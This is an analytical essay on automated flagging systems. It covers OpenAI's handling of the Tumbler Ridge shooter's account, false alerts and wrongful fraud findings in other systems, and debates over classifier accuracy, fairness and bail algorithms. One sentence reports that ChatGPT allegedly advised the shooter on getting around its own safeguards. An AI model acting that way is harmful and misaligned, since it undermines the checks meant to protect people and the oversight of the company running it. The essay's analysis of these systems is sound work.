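In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the later lawsuits, reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules, but did not contact the police because it did not see "credible and imminent planning", its standard for a referral.

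Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company found this account only after the killer's name became public.

The authorities say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI disclosed the flag and the ban ten days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

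In June, the classifier correctly flagged an account on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Reviewers agreed that the account had broken the rules, and its owner went on to kill eight people. The decision not to call the police was a human judgment about what a correct flag justified, and a more accurate classifier would not have changed it. With the second account, however, an automated system did miss somebody it was meant to find.

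### What counted as imminent

The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may well have been right that nothing was imminent in June, though this is hard to confirm because the full conversations were still not public in early December. Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send police immediately, but it works badly for somebody who is slowly becoming more dangerous, even though the police or a clinic would have more time to help that person.

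OpenAI has since loosened its standard for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

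Work on the new criteria had started "several months" before O'Leary's letter, so at least some of it probably came before the shooting. The account was already closed by then. O'Leary doesn't mention anyone rechecking the accounts OpenAI had banned under the old standard, which would have been one way to apply the new criteria to this case. An organisation that lowers its threshold for action should probably recheck such accounts routinely, since its reviewers have already confirmed that these users broke the rules.

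OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. A smaller group of cases gets a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess risk, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. Imminence is therefore still part of the standard, but reviewers can infer it from less evidence. Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal cannot undo a disclosure already made to the police.

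OpenAI has also added milder responses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this happened several times. Under the rule for when to act, a milder step needs less evidence, so these options make sense for cases that fall short of a police referral. A ban alone is an odd response to such a case because, although it stops the person from using that account, it also ends the conversation that reviewers could have kept reading.

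### What the lawsuits claim

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March, alleging that it had "specific knowledge" of the planning, according to Fortune (2026). Families of seven victims sued in California in April. Students, teachers and a principal filed 30 more complaints there on 2 September, and British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September.

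The plaintiffs' most important allegation is that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations to be "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but company leaders overruled them. One complaint alleges that leaders rejected two such recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. The September plaintiffs blame the department of Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports them as saying that the company put its reputation first. No court has tested these allegations.

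Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral. If they did, OpenAI did not follow the advice of people who could recognise the danger. Otherwise, the fault lies in the standard or in how the reviewers read the conversations, and giving reviewers more authority would not have helped.

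On 7 December OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it added that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI presents these figures as a defence of the chatbot, but if many of the refusals were about violence, they were also hundreds of further warning signs, which makes the decision not to refer her harder to justify. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards.

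Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in an open letter for not telling the police about the account, according to The Straits Times. The Government of British Columbia (2026) said the company had made "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm. The government has also asked for the chat records, but OpenAI refused to share them, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). More may come out soon, because on 3 December a federal judge rejected a blanket request to seal the conversations.

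### The accounts that led to nothing

Anyone who reads about the June flag today knows how the story ends, and the reviewers didn't. To judge their standard fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts looked about as alarming and belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Here is how the answer would change the case for a referral, with made-up numbers:

| Similar accounts for each future attacker | Chance that a referral concerns a future attacker | How many times worse than a needless referral a missed attack must be | The same, if a referral prevents only one attack in five |
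| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 | about 5,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | about 50,000 | about 250,000 |

If there were 20 such accounts, failing to refer them looks indefensible. If there were 1,000, many people would still want the referrals, since an awkward conversation with a police officer is a small harm next to eight deaths. At 50,000, the case for referral is much less clear, especially if some of the police visits go wrong.

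OpenAI does not appear to have published how many accounts it flags or bans for violence, or what happened to their owners. It does publish other counts, such as the 126,597 reports about child safety that its *Trust & transparency* page lists for the first half of 2026. The closest figure for violence is the more than 200 referrals the company made to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give an earlier figure for comparison, a breakdown by country, the number of arrests or the total number of conversations from which the referrals came.

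Outcomes for those 200 cases would help show whether the police are getting useful information. Judging whether the standard is set at the right level would also require looking at cases just below it, such as the June account. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of these numbers.

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account may also reflect hindsight, because the people saying so know what its owner did. A better test would be to mix this account into a random sample of those banned in 2025 and have reviewers who don't know the case apply the old and new criteria. If reviewers using the new criteria referred this account and only 3% of the sample, that would be impressive, but it would mean little if they referred 80%, because they would then be likely to refer almost any banned account.

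### What a lower standard would gain and cost

The main benefit of more referrals is that the police can combine a conversation with facts that a chatbot company doesn't know, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether neighbours have complained. This evidence could strengthen a weak suspicion or remove it. British Columbia's lawyers go further and write that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but nobody can show that a call would have prevented it. The police would have needed legal grounds in June to take some action that still made a difference in February.

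According to an account that Rijo summarises, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have put a man in jail over something he would never have done.

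OpenAI cited this case to support its claim that the third-quarter referrals are disrupting violent plots. But 54 days before 13 August is 20 June, so the referral must have come in the second quarter.

Referring users to the police carries other risks. When OpenAI first described its referrals, Futurism asked how the company would work out where users are, and how it would stop "swatters", people who make threats in someone else's name so that armed police turn up at that person's door. Making referrals easier would also make swatting easier. Some people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts might also stop describing them to a chatbot if they expected a visit from the police. That is a guess, but it would be perverse, because those conversations are sometimes a chance to point someone towards help.

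### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

In October 2025 a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's gun-detection software, made by Omnilert, scanned the camera feeds and flagged his crumpled Doritos bag as a possible weapon. About 20 minutes later police officers arrived, pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They searched him and found no weapon.

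Omnilert said that its reviewers saw what appeared to be a gun in the image and passed the alert to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal, Katie Smith, did not realise this and reported the alert to the police officer stationed at the school, who called the local precinct for support.

The second group of human reviewers reached the right answer, but their check failed to protect the student because the cancellation did not reach somebody who had already seen the alert and was acting on it. From then on, everyone behaved fairly sensibly given what they had heard. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had, which was that someone at a school might be carrying a gun.

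Omnilert said that the process had "functioned as intended", and the district's superintendent also defended the system. Omnilert's claim is hard to accept unless the process ends when a reviewer cancels the alert. A simple rule might have prevented the incident by requiring people to check an alert's current status before calling the police, and requiring the system to tell everyone who received an alert when someone cancels it. Checking could delay the call by a few seconds, which would matter if the gun were real.

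Raising the software's threshold would be a less attractive fix because the software would presumably miss more guns. In January 2025, Omnilert's software failed to detect the pistol of a student who killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school district said the gunman had not been close enough to the cameras.

The redress in Baltimore County was modest. Smith offered counselling to the students involved, and Omnilert said that it regretted the incident.

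### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In Baltimore County a person rejected the flag, but Michigan's unemployment agency built a system in which most fraud cases received no human review. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went into use in October 2013, compared what people had said when they claimed benefits with what employers had reported and treated discrepancies as signs of fraud.

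Some of these discrepancies came from the way the system calculated weekly income. Claimants who later sued said that it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven. Averaging would give about $460 for each of the 13 weeks, including the last seven, when the person truthfully reported no income.

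The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could automatically get a finding of fraud. The questionnaire was supposed to be a check, but the agency treated silence as proof. People who have stopped reading their messages will fail to reply whether or not they have cheated, so silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the odds of fraud.

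The agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and collect the money from people's wages and tax refunds. People could appeal, but only before a deadline, and some first learned of the finding when they noticed money missing.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
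| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to roughly 44,000 wrongful findings. Case records usually can't supply rates, but these can because the agency reviewed all the findings, not just those that people had complained about. The review did not look for fraud that the system had missed. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud had probably still been overpaid through an honest mistake.

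The second row is more worrying for anyone who thinks that adding a person will solve the problem. The error rate was about half as high when a person was involved, but it was still 44%. The staff may not account for all of that difference, because the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with. The agency may also have used "human involvement" to describe much less than a fresh look at the evidence.

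Redress took years, and some wrongly accused people went bankrupt in the meantime. The agency stopped making findings by computer alone in 2015, after claimants had gone to federal court, and by 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. In 2022, nine years after the system went into use, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

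### Thousands of bans from one bug

Even a service that makes good decisions about individual users can make the same mistake thousands of times. *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 7 July that a fault at the chat platform Discord may have led to around 8,200 wrongful bans. Like the wrong scores in Allegheny County, these bans came from broken software, not from the errors that remain when a classifier works as designed.

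If the fault lasted from some point in May until the report, it caused between about 120 and 220 wrongful bans a day. That is easy to overlook on a platform with more than 200 million monthly users. Each banned user sees only one ban, and a moderator handling the appeal sees one strange mistake and can correct it without suspecting that there are thousands more. Discord lets people appeal, but only after the ban, and readers cannot tell from the total of 8,200 how many people got their accounts back or how long they waited.

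Checking a random sample of bans every day is a better way to find this kind of fault, though it takes longer when mistakes are rare. If one ban in ten were wrong, reviewers who checked 50 bans a day would find about five mistakes on the first day. If one in 1,000 were wrong, they would need 20 days on average to find the first, and they might well take it for an ordinary error.

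## Arguments over whether accuracy should be the design goal

People disagree about whether designers should put accuracy first. It matters a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. A more accurate system would have spared many people in Michigan a false accusation of fraud, but it would not have changed OpenAI's response to a flag that was already correct. In this debate, "accuracy" usually means good prediction in general, not just the share of cases a system classifies correctly.

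### The case for putting accuracy first

People who mostly fear leaving a child in danger may never agree on a threshold with people who mostly fear needless investigations. Both should still want a better classifier, since it can reduce both kinds of error.

Statistical rules also have a long record of predicting at least as well as experts. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces it back to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess picked 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared his method with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists:

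| | Right when predicting success on parole | Right when predicting a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score did about as well as the better psychiatrist in each column, and neither psychiatrist matched it in both columns. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man.

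In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected a number of such studies in a book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked only whether an expert or a formula predicts better when both have the same information and must choose among a few possible outcomes. Recht reports two later reviews, in which experts often did as well as formulas but seldom did better. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 comparisons. The formula was better by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found much the same in 48 comparisons, with 52% favouring the formula and 10% the expert.

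A formula also gives the same score to the same facts every time. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes evidence that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

Dressel and Farid found that people with no training predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many American courts use. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants got no feedback on their answers, which is also how judges usually work.

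### The bail simulation

The best-known modern evidence comes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a model on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to jail low-risk people accused of something serious. By following the model, the courts could have cut crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The model could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

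The main objection is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed one man because he made threats in the courtroom, but a model that uses only his record will predict that he would have behaved like released men with similar records. If judges often notice such things, the simulation overstates the model's performance.

Kleinberg's team had a partial answer, because the courts assigned cases to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge 80 of another 100. The two groups of 100 should be alike, apart from chance differences. The model can then choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They don't have to guess what any of these defendants did,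 because all of them were released and their behaviour is on record. This does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the team tried a range of assumptions about them.

Judges may also have aims that the simulation leaves out. A judge might release a low earner who supports a family even if the defendant's risk is slightly higher. The law allowed judges in these cases to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which reduces this problem, but judges may not follow the law exactly. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions only where those mistakes occur gave better results, but whether replacing all of their decisions was better depended on how jail is weighed against misconduct. This is good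 evidence that many judges predict badly, but it gives much less support for having a model make every decision.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes a later study of judges who could overrule an algorithm. Their defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been, by the study's estimate, if the algorithm had released the same share of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges who did better were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances, while those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. With only 62 judges, this explanation is tentative, but it suggests that some people can recognize relevant information that the algorithm can't, and that more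 people wrongly believe they can.

### Whether the contest is fair

Meehl's example of what a formula can miss was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home. Meehl accepted that experts could notice such exceptions, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right when they claimed to have found one.

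Recht thinks that this demand decides the contest in advance. Suppose that ten people have identical records and three of them will reoffend. A forecaster who gives each of them a probability p, and whose penalty is the squared distance from what happened, has an average penalty of

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p².

The average score is smallest at p = 0.3, the group's actual rate. Other ways of scoring lead to other best answers, but each depends only on that rate. Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, the best prediction from a given record must be a statistical one. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines which method is best.

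The argument is correct, but the contest favors formulas slightly less than Recht suggests. The argument applies only when people and formulas work from the same record, so an expert who also knows about the broken leg could still do better on average, as some judges apparently do. A formula also has to estimate the group's rate from old cases, and that estimate can be wrong. Experts therefore had a real chance to win these comparisons, but they usually didn't.

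Recht is more persuasive about what an average leaves out. A person facing a decision cares about that decision, not the average over a thousand others, and a doctor or judge may weigh benefits that nobody recorded. He also points out that statistical rules go out of date. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of accuracy that did not carry over to new places. In some areas that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a claimed area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside study in 2021 found 0.63. Anyone who puts accuracy first has to measure it where people use the tool, and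 repeat the measurement periodically.

### Fairness when base rates differ

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants, counting only people who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a formula that holds for any classifier:

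false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate),

where p is the group's base rate and 1 − miss rate is the sensitivity. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same miss rate, their false-positive rates have to differ. Here are two groups of 3,000 people, with a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 30% in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
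| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful cases | 1,500 | 600 |
| Correct flags | 1,050 | 420 |
| False positives | 700 | 280 |
| Harmless cases | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 12% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a flag as a harmless person in the second. A designer could instead set the false-positive rate at 20% in both groups and keep the miss rate at 30%. Then 78% of flags in the first group would be correct but only 47% in the second, and people in the second group could complain that a flag against them is usually wrong.

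In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If a classifier had the same precision and the same miss rate for both groups, this difference alone would make its false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Defenders of accuracy can reply that a better classifier shrinks the gap in false-positive rates. If precision in the example rose to 90%, the rates would fall to about 8% and 2%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the difference would be 6 percentage points instead of 35, and far fewer innocent people in either group would get a flag. This is a good reply, but it offers little to the people who get false flags today, and it takes the base rates as given. Wang and colleagues point out that rearrest data are probably biased against black people because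 the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. Part of the gap between the base rates of 51% and 39% may therefore come from differences in policing, and a model that predicts rearrest more accurately would reproduce that part more closely.

Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical idea, and that the effect of unequal errors depends on what follows a flag. A higher false-positive rate is bad for a group if a flag leads to a longer sentence, but if it leads to an offer of help, the same rate means that more of the group's members are offered help they didn't strictly need.

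### Letting behaviour respond

The formula treats base rates as fixed, but people sometimes change what they do because of how an institution will classify them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model this. Each person decides whether to obey a rule, such as reporting income truthfully. Obeying has a cost, which varies from person to person, and it also raises the chance of a favourable decision. A person obeys if

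cost ≤ stakes × (chance of a favourable decision if they obey − chance if they don't),

where the stakes are how much better off a favourable decision leaves them.

An institution that wants equal treatment can first add some randomness to its decisions until error rates are the same in both groups, then adjust the stakes for each group until both obey equally often. Base rates are then equal, so precision is equal too, and the institution no longer has to choose between equal error rates and equal precision.

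The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would obey without any incentive, and obeying is uniformly more burdensome for the second group. The two groups reach the same level of compliance only if the second gets a bigger reward for a favourable decision. In another example, where the burden is spread differently, giving both groups the same reward raises compliance to 84% in each. In a third, identical stakes equalise the groups only if the institution rewards people for breaking the rule, which lowers compliance from 50% and 84% to 16% in both.

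Unequal stakes can be defensible, as with the fines that rise with income that Penn and Patty mention. But a fine that depends on race would be very hard to defend, and the added randomness gives some individuals worse decisions so that group averages match. The model also applies only where people can still change the behaviour in question. Penn and Patty exclude past crimes and medical diagnoses, so their solution is of little use for a pretrial score built on old convictions or a suicide flag built on health records.

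### The person at highest risk may not be the one to help

A college that can predict which students will drop out still doesn't know whom to tutor. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is almost certain to leave because he is moving to another city. Tutoring him would be a waste, even though the prediction is right.

Here is a made-up programme with 100 places and two groups of students to choose from:

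| | Would drop out without help | Would drop out with help | Dropouts prevented by 100 places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk group | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Lower-risk group | 30% | 10% | 20 |

A perfectly calibrated risk score would send all the help to the first group, where it does a quarter as much good.

The usual reply is that many decisions need only a prediction, an argument Wang and colleagues take from an earlier paper by Kleinberg and colleagues. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to know whether it will rain, because umbrellas don't affect the weather and everybody knows what umbrellas do. Wang and colleagues say they have found no social problem that works like this.

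In bail decisions, more than in most, the benefit of detention in preventing crime is close to the risk the defendant poses, because a person in jail can't commit many new offences outside it. But the simulation mostly counted missed court dates, which a court can reduce by helping people to turn up. A model that ranks defendants by risk can't show whether a reminder would have worked as well as detention. Wang and colleagues worry that the ease of predicting who should be locked up draws attention away from such alternatives.

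Risk scores still have some use for this purpose. If an intervention's only benefit is preventing harm, giving it to 100 people with a 5% risk can prevent at most about five harms, so a low risk is a good reason to direct help elsewhere. To choose well among people at higher risk, an agency needs to estimate what its help achieves, which usually takes an experiment. Wang and colleagues add that the experiment may take years and its results may not hold in other settings. Caseworkers might already roughly judge what their help achieves, as Grimon and Mills suggested about the teams in Colorado.

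### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

Suppose that 1,000 defendants each have a 20% chance of reoffending. A risk score with no predictive value rates the 500 who live on one side of town as high risk, and judges set higher bail for them. Some can't pay and lose their jobs while in jail, which raises the group's reoffending rate to 30%. The court's records now show 150 new offences among the high-risk defendants and 100 among the others. Using the score led to the 50 extra offences that make it look accurate. A model retrained on these records will rate people from that side of town as more likely to reoffend.

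There is evidence for this effect. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that higher bail can increase reoffending, and they note that charging a risky borrower more makes the loan harder to repay.

Acting on a real risk can also hide it in the data. One model for predicting which hospital patients would return learned that asthma made a return less likely. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma to intensive care, and the better treatment there kept them from coming back. A hospital that used the model to decide who could manage with less care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients' risk low.

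An accuracy test on ordinary records can't detect either problem, because the records already include the effects of what people did. An agency can detect them by withholding scores or actions at random. If the court in the example had ignored the score for a random half of defendants, it would have found a 20% rate on both sides of town. Better measurement is therefore a good reply to this objection where an agency can run such a test. But the agency then has to judge the score by what happens when people act on it, and a score that predicts well can still do badly on that measure.

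It is hard to tell how much of the accuracy that agencies report is produced by their own responses to the flags. The amount must vary a lot between uses, and in suicide prevention those responses should lower measured accuracy, because they can prevent the predicted harm.

### Equally good models can flag different people

In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, two models that were about equally good gave most applicants different scores. The same can happen with harm flags. If 100 of 1,000 cases are harmful and two classifiers each flag 150 cases, 60 of them correctly, the classifiers have the same accuracy, precision and sensitivity. Yet they could have as few as 20 flags in common, leaving 260 people whom only one classifier flags. Real models that learn from the same records will overlap much more, but where they disagree, whether a person is flagged depends on which model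 somebody happened to pick.

Wang and colleagues cite two findings that are a problem for anybody who justifies a flag by saying that the most accurate model produced it. The first is that a formula using two facts about a defendant predicts nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. The second is that models of missed court dates are so uncertain about individuals that defendants with the same true risk can be put in very different risk groups.

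The optimistic reply is that designers lose no accuracy by choosing, from equally accurate models, the one that treats groups more equally or is easier to explain. Digital Government Hub summarises an argument that the law should therefore require developers to search for less discriminatory algorithms. An agency could also build several good models and take serious action only when they agree.

Defenders of algorithms can point out that human decisions are arbitrary too, since a defendant's fate may depend on which judge is on duty. But someone who gets a harsh judge this year may get a lenient one next year. If a whole state uses one model, the same person will get the same arbitrary result in every courtroom.

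### The best partner for a reviewer

Bansal and colleagues argued in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021) that developers should train a system for how well a person decides with its help, even at some cost to its own accuracy. They consider a reviewer who either accepts the system's advice or works the case out alone. Here is a made-up example in which half of the cases are easy for the reviewer and half are hard:

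| | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Right overall | Right overall, with the reviewer deciding the easy cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | 90% | 50% | 70% | |
| Model A | 85% | 85% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Model B | 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 92.5% |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B is the better partner, because it is good at what the reviewer is bad at.

The last column assumes that the reviewer knows which cases to trust the model on. A reviewer who trusts Model B on everything will be right only 77.5% of the time and would be better off with Model A. Bansal and colleagues used a mathematical model of the reviewer, but Jabbour's experiment with deferral showed that real people don't always behave as such a model assumes. Until a designer has watched reviewers at work, the more accurate model is usually the safer choice.

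How a prediction is presented can affect decisions as much as the prediction itself. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period when bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the risk prediction. Albright thinks recommendations may protect judges who follow them from blame if they release the wrong person. If so, an agency can greatly change its staff's decisions without making its classifier more accurate, and it should choose deliberately which decisions to encourage.

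### Secrecy and the correction of errors

Organisations often refuse to explain their classifiers because people might use the explanation to cheat, or because competitors might copy the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that these reasons can be self-serving. A lender loses much more when a borrower defaults than when it rejects someone who would have repaid, so it may be content with a system that wrongly rejects many people, and secrecy stops anyone else from noticing these errors.

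They propose using the pattern of errors as a warning sign. If errors fall much more heavily on one group, or if one kind of error far outnumbers the other, regulators would presume that the organisation should disclose more unless it could show why not. Publishing error rates gives away no trade secrets and doesn't help anyone evade a flag.

What else to disclose can depend on who is asking. According to Wang and colleagues, mistakes in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants have no way to challenge the information behind their score. Showing a defendant the convictions on file would help correct errors and would hardly help anyone cheat, since he can't change his past. But defendants are also asked whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to "send them a clear message", and anybody who learned how that answer counts could choose the one that lowers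 their score.

Making one kind of error more often than another can be deliberate and defensible, as Durham's police argued it was for their tool. The proposal allows for this, because a force could answer the presumption by publishing its reasons. Getting the full pattern of errors is a harder problem, because a regulator would first have to make organisations look for the harmful cases they missed.

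Which system is best also depends on how many errors get corrected. If a secret system is wrong in 5% of cases and an open one in 7%, but people get half of the open system's errors corrected, only 3.5% of its decisions stay wrong. Appeals take money and staff time, though, and Wang and colleagues think that handling them properly would use up much of the saving that makes these systems attractive.

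### Whether to decide by prediction at all

Wang and colleagues go further than any one of these objections. They use "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and then base a decision about them on that prediction. Child-protection scores are an example, but matching known abuse images is not, because it doesn't predict what will happen to anyone.

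Wang and colleagues invite readers to imagine a state that abolishes the minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of an accident. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their scores. Teenagers who pass think they are safe drivers and take more risks, while those who fail can't find out why. Accidents fall by less than the state expected. Most people would dislike this scheme, and Wang and colleagues think we accept similar ones only because we are used to them.

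To test the idea, they searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples and chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's tool. They checked each against seven objections, among them the gap between prediction and intervention, poor proxies for harm, changing populations and the lack of a real way to appeal. They found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so the developer should have to justify a system before anyone uses it. (The abstract of the 2024 journal version, by the same Wang and colleagues, puts it differently and says that these concerns make the approach "fail on its own terms".)

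The 56 findings are weaker than they sound. Many are partial, meaning that the evidence comes from a similar system or from the researchers' own reasoning. All seven findings for a life-insurance tool called Velogica are partial. The researchers also compared the systems with their developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a tool that fell well short of those promises could still be better than what it replaced.

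The main reply to the critique is that the alternatives may be worse, and the bail research gives this some support. If a court stops using a score, the judge still has to guess which defendants will return to court, and many judges guess badly. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They suggest that an agency could instead use a simple published rule, since well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. It could also hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt that this would suit bail, or try to reduce the shortage that forces it to choose.

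A simple rule still relies on prediction. A hotline that investigates every report about a baby is predicting that babies are at greater risk, though more crudely than a classifier would. The advantage is that anyone can read the rule, argue about it and check whether the hotline followed it.

Putting the burden of proof on developers seems right when a government can take away someone's liberty or children and that person has no alternative. Wang and colleagues would ask for less proof when the stakes are low or people have a choice. Good evidence can also meet the burden. A county that has run a randomised trial and measured injuries to children has a much stronger case than one that can only cite its tool's area under the curve.

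### What a perfect classifier would leave unanswered

A classifier that never made a mistake would have a false-positive rate of zero for every group, so Chouldechova's conflict would disappear. Two such classifiers would always flag the same people, and neither would need a reviewer with different strengths. These objections are about what to do while classifiers still make errors. They are good reasons to consider more than overall accuracy when choosing a model, but not to want worse predictions.

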